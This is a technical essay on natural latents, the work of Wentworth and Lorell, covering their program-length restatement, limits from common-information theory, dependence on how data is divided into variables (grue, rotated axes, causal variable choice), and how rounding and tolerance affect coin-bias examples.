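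### The same information in an unusable form

Even when Alice and Bob agree exactly, the freedom to rename values can make a natural latent as unreadable to Alice as the mediator in the earlier example, Bob's encrypted copy of X1. Suppose her latent is the temperature of a gas, rounded to a tenth of a degree, and his is the same number encrypted with a fixed secret key. His version satisfies both conditions with exactly the same errors as hers. But 20.0 and 20.1 degrees may have completely different labels in his version, and nobody can tell from two labels which gas is hotter without decrypting them or checking what they imply about the molecules.

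Translations between isomorphic latents can be arbitrarily complicated. A latent with 2^k equally likely values contains k bits, and its values can be relabeled in (2^k)! ways. Specifying one relabeling takes about 2^k × (k − 1.44) bits, and for most relabelings no program is much shorter. With k = 20, a typical translation table takes about 19 million bits, although the latent contains only 20. A translation that encrypts the values has a short program, but someone without the key may never find it.

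Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only "in principle", and an arbitrary renaming doesn't break that promise. How useful the promise is in practice depends on the size of the latent.

If the latent is the colour of a bike, with ten equally common values, even an arbitrary renaming is a minor nuisance, because someone who saw both labels for the same bikes would see all ten colours after about 29 bikes on average. Learning an arbitrary table for a 20-bit latent this way would take about 15 million examples, which is feasible for a computer but not for a person. If a 128-bit latent is encrypted with a good modern cipher and a 128-bit key, examples hardly help, and trying every key at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years.

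Human concepts seem to agree in form as well as in information, but the theorem explains only the agreement in information. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings almost completely before hearing it. A child whose concepts were arbitrary scramblings of her parents' concepts could not learn so quickly.

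The gap matters for one of the intended uses. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the two conditions as a tool for connecting the internals of a neural network's model with those of a human's. If a researcher showed that some activity inside a network was a natural latent over the same observables as a human concept, she would know that it carried the same information, but she would still need a way to read it. To guarantee that she could read it, the definition would have to limit the translating program's length or number of steps, both of which depend on the machine that runs it.

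## What happens when the same conditions are stated in program lengths?

Wentworth and Lorell have also restated their two conditions in terms of program length, which removes the need for a probability distribution. The restatement also shows which features of natural latents depend on Shannon's theory.

### Ordering a drink by pointing

They pose the problem as a story about a bar. A customer in a foreign country points at another patron's unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a drawing on the menu to check, the customer says yes, and the drink that arrives is the kind the customer expected. The customer and the bartender are both *Solomonoff inductors*, ideal reasoners who predict with Solomonoff's universal prior and therefore favour short programs that reproduce everything they have seen.

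Two gestures are far too little data for the customer or the bartender to learn the other's categories from scratch. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender by strength, the customer might ask for a blue drink and get a pink one. Compression theory usually treats the shortest program as a black box, so it can't explain much about categories, which would be parts inside the program.

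The story assumes that both agents already divide the bar into the same individual drinks, x1, ..., xn, and that both observe all of them. Wentworth and Lorell call this their "most egregious simplification". The drinks are the observables, so the new version depends on the division into variables as much as the old one does.

### The two conditions for strings

Each drink is now a long binary string. A machine reads a shared part Λ and a private part φi, and prints xi.

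- *Mediation*: for some φ1, ..., φn, the total length of Λ, φ1, ..., φn is within ε bits of the minimum that prints all the strings.
- *Redundancy*: for each i, there is some φ′i such that Λ and φ′i together are within ε′ bits of the shortest pair that prints xi alone.

Under mediation, the length of Λ counts once for the whole collection, so putting anything that several drinks share in Λ shortens the total. Redundancy counts that length in full for each drink, so anything in Λ that one drink doesn't use adds length without helping to describe that drink.

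The three-bit example still works if we replace each bit with a block of 1,000 random bits. Let x1 be the block s followed by the block t1, and let x2 be s followed by t2. The table shows the total length in bits for three choices of Λ, excluding a small amount of code.

| Λ | Both strings | x1 alone | x2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| s and t1 | 3,000 | 2,000 | **3,000** |
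| empty | **4,000** | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Minimum possible | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Only s meets both conditions. Putting t1 in Λ wastes 1,000 bits when someone describes x2 alone, and an empty Λ means stating s twice.

### Why the theorem survives the translation

Suppose Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same strings. Then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)).

Here K(Λ′|Λ) is the length of the shortest program that prints Λ′ when given Λ, K(x) is the complexity of all the strings together, and O(...) means "at most a fixed multiple of". The proof has three steps.

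1. By redundancy, a short program can compute Λ′ from any one of the strings. Λ′ and φ′i form a near-shortest program for xi, and a string has few near-shortest programs. Someone who has xi can run all programs of the right length and pick out this one by its place in the order in which they print xi and halt. Stating that place takes few bits.
2. By mediation, the strings share almost nothing beyond Λ. If φ1 and φ2 both stated the same 500 bits, moving those bits into Λ would save 500 bits, but the description is already within ε bits of the shortest.
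3. Anything in Λ′ that Λ lacks would be computable from x1 and also from x2, so the two strings would share it even given Λ. By step 2, there is almost nothing of that kind.

The last step is the Shannon proof again, with program lengths in place of entropies. It gives the same three error terms, plus some logarithms:

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(x1:x2|Λ) + K(Λ′|x1) + K(Λ′|x2) + O(log K(x)).

The logarithmic terms account for bookkeeping, such as marking where one string ends and the next begins. They enter mainly through the chain rule, by which the complexity of a pair is the complexity of the first string plus that of the second given the first. Romashchenko and Zimand (2017), in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory*, point out that this rule follows easily from the definition of entropy but needs a nontrivial proof for program lengths. The logarithm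 of a million is only about 20, so these terms are small for rich data unless the constants multiplying them are large. Wentworth and Lorell do not calculate these constants, which depend on the machine. Telling n strings apart can also take about n log n bits, which matters if there are many short strings.

Two natural latents over the same strings are therefore isomorphic in the sense that a short program computes each from the other. The bartender makes a new drink by feeding fresh noise to his latent. The customer's latent contains nearly the same information, so the new drink fits it as well as the old ones did.

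When there are several kinds of drink, both agents look for a grouping in which each group has its own natural latent and different groups share no information. For example, among eight drinks, one latent might cover the first, second, fifth and seventh, another the third and fourth, and another the sixth and eighth. If such a grouping exists, it is unique, because drinks that share information must be in the same group and drinks that share none must be in different groups. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how approximation affects this. Two kinds of drink that share 50 bits could count as one kind or two, depending on the tolerance. Many collections have no such grouping. In the weather example, all three towns share information about the season, but only two of them also share information about the rain.

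### When the two agents use different machines

So far, the customer and bartender have used the same reference machine. Wentworth and Lorell note in a footnote that different machines are easy to allow if the tolerances are increased by the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other. How much this increase matters depends on how much the drinks have in common.

Suppose the interpreters needed to translate both ways between the two machines total 10,000 bits. By the customer's standards, the bartender's latent may then miss each condition by 10,000 bits. With two drinks, the inequality above allows up to 20,000 bits of the bartender's latent to be missing from the customer's, ignoring smaller terms.

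If the drinks share 10 million bits, this is 0.2 per cent of the shared content, and the two latents must agree on nearly everything. If they share only a 1,000-bit recipe, the guarantee is useless. Even an empty string passes both conditions, because stating the recipe twice wastes only 1,000 bits.

Using more drinks of the same kind solves only part of this problem. With 100 drinks, an empty latent would require stating the recipe 99 extra times, which takes 99,000 more bits, so an empty latent no longer meets the conditions. But the redundancy condition applies to each drink separately, so each latent may still contain 10,000 bits unrelated to the recipe, such as an interpreter. Each added drink brings more private noise without making the recipe longer.

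Background knowledge raises a similar issue. Real drinks of different kinds share a lot, such as water, glasses and the laws of physics, so the groups would not be independent as they stand. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let the machine consult a database of what both agents already know, and give this as the main reason to expect simple structure in a complicated world. Building in a database is a choice of reference machine, and any difference between the two agents' databases also adds to the tolerances.

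The agreement between the agents therefore comes from the two structural conditions, not from Shannon information as such. The same proof works for entropy and for program length because both obey the chain rule. The choice of measure determines only whether someone has to supply a distribution or a machine. With program length, the chapters of one novel can share the names of its characters, whereas with entropy they had nothing in common because the novel had probability 1.

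### How useful is a short translation?

For Shannon information, Wentworth and Lorell prove only that one latent is a function of the other. That function can be arbitrarily complicated. The program-length theorem limits the length of the program that computes one latent from the other.

This guarantee covers only one pair of strings, while a function in Shannon's theory has to work for every value the latent might take. If the latent has only 20 bits, the translating program can store the answer, and it may not work for the next kind of drink. A 1,000-bit program can't store the answer for a latent of 10 million bits, so it has to use a real similarity between the two strings.

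The theorem doesn't limit the program's running time or show how to find the program. If each private part stores the key, an encrypted copy of a long latent can still satisfy both conditions to within a few thousand bits. Someone without the key is then no better off than in the Shannon version. Shortest descriptions are also uncomputable, so real agents could only check the conditions approximately.

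### What a reviewer found missing

A published review welcomed the result because it suggested that natural latents don't just come from a fondness for *Bayesian networks*, the diagrams of dependence used in the original proofs. The reviewer mainly objected that the work contained no rigorous examples and no proof that natural latents for strings exist. The reviewer tentatively suggested a construction that feeds long random strings to a complex program Λ that always halts and uses the outputs as x1, ..., xn.

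This also requires each output to reveal the program. If Λ merely copies its input and is complex only because it has 1,000 random bits in a comment, the outputs reveal nothing about those bits, and redundancy fails. The strings built from s, t1 and t2 meet this requirement with high probability, but they are about as simple as an example can be.

The reviewer also suspected a link to *sophistication*, a measure from algorithmic statistics of how much of a shortest description is structure and how much is noise. Both ideas separate signal from noise, but the same example shows that they can differ. The minimal sufficient statistic of x1 and x2 taken together records only that they begin with the same 1,000 bits, and the bits count as noise because they are random. The natural latent is those shared bits, because it includes whatever the strings have in common, even if it has no pattern.

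The reviewer also thought that real categories depend partly on what people care about, which the two conditions leave out. For example, a customer who avoids alcohol cares a great deal about the one bit that encodes whether a drink contains any, but not about the thousands of bits that describe the garnish. The reviewer suggested that rate-distortion theory, which allows some errors to matter more than others, might partly address this.

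The proof's diagrams connect strings instead of random variables. They were also new to the reviewer, but they have a precedent. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) replaces conditional independence with the absence of conditional algorithmic mutual information, so that researchers can infer causal graphs from similarities between single objects. Daniel C applies the idea to the agents' entire world models in *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov condition* (2025). He looks for the most compressed way to split both models into overlapping parts, and treats the computations that both models use as their shared abstractions.

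### How often do two strings have a natural latent?

For two strings x and y, the counterpart of Gács and Körner's common information is the length of the longest string that one can compute from either x or y alone with only a few bits of help, usually a number proportional to the logarithm of the length of x and y. Up to terms of that size, it is never more than the mutual information, K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), and *Information Distance* (2010) notes that it can be very low even when the mutual information is large. A natural latent requires the two quantities to be about equal, because it must be computable from each string and account for everything they share.

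Romashchenko and Zimand show how they can differ with an example from geometry. Alice has a random line, given by a slope and an intercept, and Bob has a random point on it, given by two coordinates. All four numbers come from a finite number system with 2^1000 elements, so each takes 1,000 bits. The line and the point take 2,000 bits each, but the pair takes only 3,000, because someone who knows the line needs only one coordinate to locate the point. These are the same three complexities as for x1 and x2 above, and the mutual information is again 1,000 bits.

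But the line and the point have no natural latent. Suppose a rule gave every line a label that one could also compute from any point on the line. Two lines that cross share a point, so they would need the same label. Two parallel lines would too, because some third line crosses both. Every line would therefore have the same label, so the label would carry no information about the line. A harder argument gives much the same result for almost all such pairs when a few extra bits of information are available. So the complexities of two strings and of the pair don't determine whether a natural latent exists.

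By talking, two people can extract shared information that they couldn't extract by computation alone. If Alice announces her slope, Bob can work out her intercept from his point, and they then share a 1,000-bit string. Romashchenko and Zimand prove that, for any two strings, two people who each hold one and know the three complexities can agree on a secret of about as many bits as the mutual information by talking in public. But such a secret need not be a natural latent. In this example the secret is the intercept, which Alice can read off her line but Bob can't work out from his point alone.

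Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, showed that the bad case is typical. If a table has a row and a column for every 2,000-bit string, and 2^3000 cells are marked at random as the pairs that can occur, the table is almost always as bad as possible. An exhaustive search will find a bad table that has a short description, and most of its marked pairs have roughly the same complexities as the line and the point. A natural latent for such a pair would have 1,000 bits and leave 1,000 bits of each string to be stated privately. But any string that leaves only 1,000 bits of each must have about 2,000 bits itself, which is as long as a full copy of one of the two.

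Noisy copies are a milder case. Two random million-bit strings that differ in 11 per cent of their positions share about 500,000 bits of information. Razenshteyn's bound implies that, for most such pairs, no string meets both conditions unless the tolerance is at least about 20,000 bits. This minimum grows in proportion to the length of the strings.

These theorems show that natural latents are rare among arbitrary relations between strings, but relations in the world are not arbitrary. Shared content survives noise if each string repeats it often enough. If both strings contained 101 noisy copies of each of 1,000 shared bits, with 11 per cent of the copies wrong, a majority vote within either string would almost certainly recover all 1,000. A photograph of a red bike has this kind of repetition, because thousands of its pixels show the same paint.

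## Does the abstraction change when the variables are redrawn?

Every result so far, whether in entropies or program lengths, starts from observables that someone has already separated. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on some way to divide the data into X1 and X2, and their theorems only compare latents over that pair. A natural latent is unique once the variables are fixed, but the definition could still be replacing an arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of variables. We can test this by keeping the data and all the probabilities the same and changing only the division into variables.

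### Three bits, divided differently

The earlier example had three independent fair bits, S, N1 and N2. The observables were X1 = (S, N1) and X2 = (S, N2), and the natural latent was S. Suppose another observer records the same bits as Y1 = (N1, S) and Y2 = (N1, N2). Each pair of variables determines the other, so both observers have the same information and the same probabilities. But N1 is now in both variables, while S and N2 are each in only one, so the natural latent is N1. Since S and N1 are independent, knowing one observer's abstraction gives no information about the other's.

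The common part can also be a combination of the original bits. The *exclusive or* of S and N1, written S⊕N1, is 0 when the two bits match and 1 when they differ. Let Z1 = (S⊕N1, S) and Z2 = (S⊕N1, N2). Across the eight equally likely outcomes, the three bits S⊕N1, S and N2 take each of their eight possible combinations exactly once. They are therefore independent fair bits, so the calculation for X1 and X2 applies unchanged, and the natural latent is S⊕N1.

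| First variable | Second variable | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| S, N1 | S, N2 | S |
| N1, S | N1, N2 | N1 |
| N2, S | N2, N1 | N2 |
| S⊕N1, S | S⊕N1, N2 | S⊕N1 |
| S⊕N2, S | S⊕N2, N1 | S⊕N2 |
| N1⊕N2, N1 | N1⊕N2, S | N1⊕N2 |
| S⊕N1⊕N2, S | S⊕N1⊕N2, N1 | S⊕N1⊕N2 |
| S | N1, N2 | a constant |

The first seven rows cover every way of combining the three bits with exclusive or. Each combination is the natural latent of a pair of variables that together determine the same state, and any two of the seven are independent. In the last row the variables are independent, so they have nothing in common.

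The same construction works for any of the 35 ways to split the eight outcomes into two halves of four, not only those defined by exclusive or. For example, the outcomes can be split by whether most of the three bits are 1. An observer can number the four outcomes within each half using two further bits, then define two variables that each contain which half the outcome is in and a different one of the further bits. The natural latent is then which half the outcome is in.

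A cruder construction works for any data and any function f of the data. The first variable is all the data, and the second is f alone. Both determine f, and the two are independent given f because knowing f fixes the second variable. Any summary is therefore an exact natural latent for some pair of variables, just as any string has a one-bit program on some universal machine. This pair is contrived, because one variable contains the other. The seven pairs in the table are harder to dismiss, since each has two 2-bit variables that share 1 bit, like X1 and X2.

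The abstraction can change when the variables are redrawn because entropy doesn't depend on the names of the outcomes, a property that looked like an advantage earlier. Without variables, a distribution over eight outcomes is just a list of eight probabilities, so all the structure the two conditions detect comes from how the variables group the outcomes.

### Turning the axes

Continuous measurements have the same problem. Suppose a ship drifts overnight by a random distance A east or west and an independent random distance B north or south. Both are Gaussian, with a variance of 9 for A and 1 for B. A constant is an exact natural latent for A and B because they share no information.

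A second navigator uses axes turned by 45 degrees and records

U = (A + B)/√2 and V = (A − B)/√2.

Each of these has variance (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and their covariance is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which is about 0.74 bits here. A turn of 10 degrees would give about 0.14 bits.

The second navigator's variables, U and V, are dependent even though the ship's drift is the same, and no good natural latent explains that dependence. An exact one is impossible because any value of U can occur with any value of V. The smallest mediator contains log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information about U and V. The identity that links Wyner's measure to a latent's errors then implies that every mediator has a total stochastic redundancy error of at least 0.85 bits.

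Conversely, for any two correlated variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, some rotation of the axes gives two independent variables, so whether such a pair has anything in common depends on the choice of axes.

### How this differs from dependence on a machine

A change of variables re-encodes the whole dataset by some reversible rule g. For program length, this is the same as a change of reference machine. Let V be a machine that runs a program on U and then undoes g. A program prints x on V exactly when it prints g(x) on U, so

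K_V(x) = K_U(g(x)) for every string x.

The invariance theorem therefore limits the effect of any fixed computable re-encoding to a constant. The constant is small if g has a short program, but it can be large. In the earlier example, g swaps a string of zeros with a record of a million coin flips, so its program must contain the record.

Suppose g swaps the roles of S and N1 in each of a million independent copies of the three bits. A short loop can carry out the swap, so the complexity of the data changes by perhaps a hundred bits. The natural latent changes from the million values of S to the million values of N1, and neither list gives any information about the other.

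| Change | Shortest program for the data | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| a new reference machine | changes by at most a constant number of bits | stays the same |
| a new division into variables | changes by at most a constant number of bits | can change completely |

An invariance theorem for variables would have to be roughly that, for any two rules for dividing data into variables, there is a constant c such that the natural latent under one rule leaves at most c bits of uncertainty about the natural latent under the other, however long the data. The example of the million copies is a counterexample, because the uncertainty grows by one bit with each copy while the length of the swapping rule stays the same. More data makes the choice of machine relatively less important, but it does not reconcile the two observers here.

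A weaker guarantee holds for small changes. If someone moves a piece of data M from X1 to X2, each error of a latent rises by at most H(M), the entropy of M. For example, X1 may reveal less about the latent without M, but the loss is at most H(M) bits. Small disagreements about where one variable ends and the next begins therefore do little harm if the latent contains much more information than the disputed piece.

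Temperature survives a change in the boundary between two chunks of gas because each chunk still has plenty of molecules from which to estimate it. The guarantee doesn't explain this stability, since stating a temperature takes perhaps ten bits and even a thin layer of gas between the chunks contains vastly more.

### Green and grue stones

Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds, which Neth applied to universal machines, was originally about the choice of predicates. A second word, "bleen", reverses "grue". It applies to things examined before time t if they are blue and to all other things if they are green.

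Let G be 0 for a green stone and 1 for a blue one, and let T be 0 if someone examined the stone before t and 1 otherwise. Then G⊕T is 0 for grue stones and 1 for bleen ones. Green and blue can be defined from grue and bleen in the same way, because G = (G⊕T)⊕T. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the time to define "green".

Natural latents handle this puzzle better than one might expect. Suppose two stones from the same seam have the same colour S, and N1 and N2 record whether someone examined each stone before t. Each stone is one observable, so X1 is (S, N1) and X2 is (S, N2). A speaker who records whether each stone is grue or bleen, and whether someone examined it before t, is only renaming the values of each observable. She therefore finds the same natural latent as everyone else, the shared colour. Whether the first stone is grue, S⊕N1, fails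 the redundancy condition because she can't tell from the second stone whether someone examined the first before t.

This answer depends on the probabilities and on treating each stone as a variable. For someone who expected stones from one seam to be all grue or all bleen, grueness would be a natural latent. If the variables are Z1 and Z2 instead, the natural latent is S⊕N1, even with the ordinary probabilities. Z2 records whether the first stone is grue and when someone examined the second, so it isn't a description of either stone. The two conditions can rule out a gruesome property of stones but not a gruesome list of variables.

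Philosophers meet the same difficulty when they try to say which properties are natural. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, examine Peter Gärdenfors's theory, which represents concepts as regions of a geometric space. The theory requires natural concepts to be convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. In a space of colours and times, green is convex but grue is not, because its region jumps from green to blue at time t. Gärdenfors himself asked whether people could choose a space that makes their favourite properties natural. If the axes were time and the grue-bleen scale, green's region would be the one that splits at t.

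Gärdenfors appeals to evolution to limit this freedom, since creatures with useless concepts would have died out. Scholz and Vosgerau object that this explains which concepts are efficient for a mind without showing that they match divisions in the world. They describe a related problem for David Lewis's view that the laws of nature are the axioms of the system that best describes all the facts. If the vocabulary is unrestricted, the best system may have a single law. Lewis dealt with this by assuming that some properties are perfectly natural.

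### The same problem in causal inference

*Counterfactuals and Grue* describes another popular answer to Goodman. If nobody had observed a particular green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. This answer relies on facts about what would happen if something were different. Researchers in causal inference try to establish such facts from data, but they also have to choose variables.

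Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles at positions P1 and P2 along a line. The positions are independent Gaussian variables with a variance of 1, and each particle stays where it is unless something moves it. He then describes the same system with

C = 2·P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2·P2.

C and D each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, the same as for the second navigator's readings. Their correlation is therefore 0.8, but neither causes the other. They also have no common cause, because P1 and P2 are just another description of C and D at the same moment. This violates a standard assumption of causal inference, that variables with no causal connection are independent.

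Experiments don't show which description is right. Suppose P1 = 2 and P2 = 3, so that C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone changes C to 3 and D to 6, so changing one variable in the first description changes both in the second. Likewise, lowering C to 4 while keeping D at 8 requires moving both particles, the first to 0 and the second to 4. Spirtes grants that only P1 and P2 belong to separate places, which gives a physical reason to prefer them in this case.

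He also shows that a redrawn variable can make an experiment ambiguous. Let A and B be independent bits, and let C now be A⊕B. An experimenter can change C only by changing A or B. Changing C alone means changing B if she describes the system with C and A, but it means changing A if she describes it with C and B. Someone who has only C has no natural way to decide which experiment counts as changing it.

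The freedom to redraw variables is limited in some settings. Two binary variables can be turned into two others in only 24 one-to-one ways, so redescription can account for only a few of the possible associations between them. For Gaussian variables related by linear equations, Spirtes concludes that redescription can account for any association. In that case, a correlation alone gives no evidence about whether one variable causes the other.

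Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result to linear causal models in general. He takes Spirtes' example to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables, and he examines how far interventions or a preference for simpler systems can help choose one. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, agrees that different variables can lead to different causal conclusions, but he assumes that some choices are better than others and defends several criteria for choosing. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, gives more weight to what scientists have available, such as measurements, data and modelling techniques, and calls this the "tyranny of availability".

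### Doubts about universal abstractions

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner formalised several theorems from Wentworth's programme on the natural abstraction hypothesis. One of their objections was that the programme depends on a choice of variables. Wentworth replied that the local causal structure of the physical world strongly favours some ways of dividing it into variables over others. One of the critics doubted that every reasonable change of variables could be broken down into local steps.

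Another sceptic of universal abstractions points to how observers get their data. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures all come from instruments that people designed to record what they thought mattered. More such datasets give a broader picture of the world as people measure it. If several minds learn the same concepts from these records, they may agree because the records already divide the world in a particular way. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that other divisions would yield the same concepts, though this doesn't show that they would yield different ones.

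A reader's comment on a post by Wentworth and Lorell describes an ordinary concept that fails under one apparently reasonable division into variables. The example uses three-dimensional scans of many animals, divided into tiny cubes, with each variable listing the atoms in one cube. Knowing that a scan shows a dog tells us a lot about the overall arrangement of the atoms but almost nothing about the contents of any one cube. We also usually can't tell from one cube whether the animal is a dog or a cat, unless the cube happens to contain a piece of DNA that distinguishes them.

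Such information, which the variables provide only together, is called *synergistic*. In the three-bit example, N1⊕N2 is synergistic over X1 and X2, because either variable alone gives no information about it but the two together determine it. N1⊕N2 is the natural latent under the division in the sixth row of the table. "Dog" might similarly become redundant if each variable were a whole limb or organ.

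In another comment on the same work by Wentworth and Lorell, a defender of the approach accepts that the choice of axes is "a separate degree of freedom". The defender describes concepts such as "dog" as clusters in data, and argues that the data leave only a few candidate clusters once the axes are fixed. The defender also expects the important clusters to survive a change of axes. This could well be true of dogs, which differ from cats in many ways at once, but it is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the two conditions.

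### Is it just a different question?

The most direct defence is that redrawing the variables changes the question. S is what X1 and X2 have in common, and N1 is what Y1 and Y2 have in common. Anyone who checks will find both statements true. Demski's reading of condensation, in which concepts are objective relative to the questions someone cares about, offers the same defence.

This works well when the question is already settled. If someone asks what two photographs have in common, the answer still holds even though two other images, made by scrambling the pixels of both, would have something else in common. The different latents also don't conflict, since one observer can use all seven combinations of the three bits for different purposes.

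But a compression theorist can say the same thing, since "the shortest program for x on machine U" and "the shortest program for x on machine V" are also different questions, each with a definite answer. If making the question explicit removes the arbitrariness, then the choice of reference machine was never a problem. The defence of natural latents therefore depends on a further claim, that people have better reasons for choosing variables than for choosing machines. This is often true, because people can point to two photographs or two regions of a gas and want to know about them, while hardly anyone has a reason to care about one universal machine rather than another.

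The defence is weakest for the prediction Wentworth and Lorell most want to make with their theory, that different minds will share concepts. Suppose Alice thinks in terms of X1 and X2, while Bob thinks in terms of Y1 and Y2. They give the same probability to all eight outcomes, so no observation could favour one over the other. Each has an exact natural latent. But Bob's latent, N1, leaves a full bit of dependence between X1 and X2, so it doesn't meet the assumption of the translation theorem, and it contains no information about Alice's S. If Alice explained her variables, Bob could easily work out S. The theorem guarantees a translation between their latents only if they share a pair of variables.

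Describing the variables can take far more bits than stating the data. There are about 2^500,000 ways to divide 1,000 bits into two 500-bit variables using only exclusive or, so identifying a typical one takes about 500,000 bits, or 500 times the length of the data. A few divisions, such as the first half and the second half, have much shorter descriptions, and two agents who preferred short descriptions would probably consider these first. But their choice would then depend on the language again, because a language with short names for Y1 and Y2 may need longer expressions for X1 and X2.

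## How much depends on the size of the parts and the tolerated error?

The observers in the last section recombined bits from different variables. Suppose a modeller rules that out and keeps one basic variable for each coin flip, magnet or atom. The modeller must still decide how many of these variables make up one observable, how finely to record the latent and how large an error to accept.

### Three flips, or two groups of 500

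Suppose the three observables are flips of a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Redundancy requires that any single flip determine the latent. A flip has only two outcomes, so an exact latent must be either a constant or equivalent to the first flip. The first flip fails because the second leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about it. The constant fails, as it did for the two flips from the bag, because it explains none of the dependence between flips. The bias would explain the dependence, but one flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether the bias is even above one half, and two flips leave 0.70 bits.

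If the coin is instead flipped 1,000 times, with the first 500 flips as one observable and the last 500 as the other, the bias still mediates exactly, and each group now gives an estimate of it with a typical error of about 0.02. The bias is now an approximate natural latent, although the coin is the same. When a reader asked how three flips differ in principle from 1,000, Wentworth replied that the only difference is how good the approximation is.

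The tolerance matters even for three flips. Their total dependence is 0.21 bits, so the constant meets both conditions at a tolerance of 0.25 bits. The claim that three flips have no natural latent can hold only at a smaller tolerance.

How someone splits the 1,000 flips hardly matters, as long as both groups are large. Odd-numbered and even-numbered flips work as well as the first and second halves. Each group of 500 leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the bias is above one half. A group of 300 leaves 0.075 bits, and a group of ten leaves 0.39.

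### How finely should someone record the bias?

No finite number of flips determines a real number exactly, so the exact bias has an infinite redundancy error and must be rounded. The table shows the two errors for two groups of 500 flips when the latent specifies only which interval of a given width contains the bias.

| Width of step | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 bits | 2.5 bits |
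| 0.1 | 0.4 bits | 0.6 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.9 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 0.01 | 2.8 bits | under 0.01 bits |
| 0.001 | 6.1 bits | almost 0 |

Finer steps keep more of the 3.4 bits that the two groups share, so they leave less dependence unexplained, but they also make the latent harder to determine from one group. Wentworth and Lorell estimate that the remaining uncertainty about the bias is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of flips in a group, so the useful step sizes are near that value. For 500 flips, it is about 0.045. Below that, halving the step adds nearly a full bit of redundancy error and explains almost no additional dependence.

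The best equal-width rounding, with about twelve steps, still has an error of roughly half a bit on each condition. With a million flips in each group, the best steps are much narrower, but the errors are still about half a bit. Even without rounding, a second group of the same size always adds about half a bit of information about the bias, because doubling the data narrows the estimate by a factor of √2. More flips do make the error smaller relative to the information the two groups share, which is about 8.9 bits for groups of a million flips.

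The same applies to a temperature, or to any other continuous quantity that two equal samples estimate with independent errors. It does not apply when the possibilities are well separated, as with the earlier bag of two biased coins. There, the chance that 500 flips point to the wrong coin is less than one in 10^100, so grouping gives a latent that is practically exact.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* qualifies its claims about a die's bias with "to reasonable precision" but does not specify what precision is reasonable. The modeller chooses the precision, and two modellers can choose differently. If one rounds the bias down to a tenth and the other rounds it to the nearest tenth, their latents have almost the same errors, but knowing one latent leaves about 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the other. The uniqueness theorem allows this because, with errors of half a bit, it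 guarantees agreement only to within about 1.5 bits.

This disagreement is harmless in practice, because both modellers are tracking the same quantity and their values differ by at most a tenth. But Shannon entropy doesn't take into account how close two values are. The values 0.499 and 0.501 count as either identical or completely distinct, depending on where the steps fall.

Miller (2026), in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference*, works with an entropy that does have one. The user supplies a *similarity kernel*, a number K(x, x′) between 0 and 1 that states how interchangeable two values are for the task at hand. The entropy is

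H_K(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/τ(x)), where τ(x) = Σ K(x, x′) p(x′).

Here τ(x) is the average similarity of x to a randomly drawn value. If distinct values have similarity 0, the measure is ordinary entropy. If values have similarity 1 when they fall in the same rounding step and 0 otherwise, it is the entropy of the rounded variable.

In one of Miller's examples, three states lie in a row and the similarity halves with each step between them. If they are equally likely, their entropy is 0.71 bits when similarity is taken into account, compared with the usual 1.58. Merging the first two lowers it to 0.37, so the merger loses 0.34 bits of distinctions that mattered.

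A kernel removes the need for steps in the coin example. If the similarity between two biases falls exponentially with their difference, on a scale of 0.1, then 500 flips leave at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the bias. Someone still has to choose the scale, but the choice is now explicit and depends on a stated purpose. The proof that a mediator determines every redundant variable also assumes that learning a fact never raises the average uncertainty about something else, but with some kernels it can. Miller proves that this doesn't happen with the exponential kernel on a line, which covers the coin.

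The modeller also chooses the tolerance ε. As the rare alarm example showed, the theorems guarantee little unless ε is small compared with the information in the latent. For a latent of three or four bits, the choice of ε can determine whether a natural latent exists.

### Any one observable, or any all but one

Weak redundancy, which requires only that the latent remain recoverable when any one observable is removed, seems to avoid the need for groups. But its proven bound is much weaker, as with the 1,000 die rolls earlier.

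Suppose Λ mediates exactly between n observables, and any n − 1 of them leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ′. Tell someone who knows Λ the observables one at a time. Given Λ, the observables are independent, so each one reveals no more about Λ′ than it would if all the others were already known. At that point, at most ε bits remain to reveal. After n − 1 observables, at most ε bits of uncertainty are left, so

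H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ nε.

Let Λ′ be whether the bias is above one half. Any 999 flips leave 0.041 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, so the bound for single flips is 41 bits, which is useless for a variable that contains only one bit. If the flips are grouped into two observables of 500 flips each, either group leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty, so the bound is about 0.12 bits. The latent and the flips are the same in both calculations, but the second adds up two small errors instead of 1,000.

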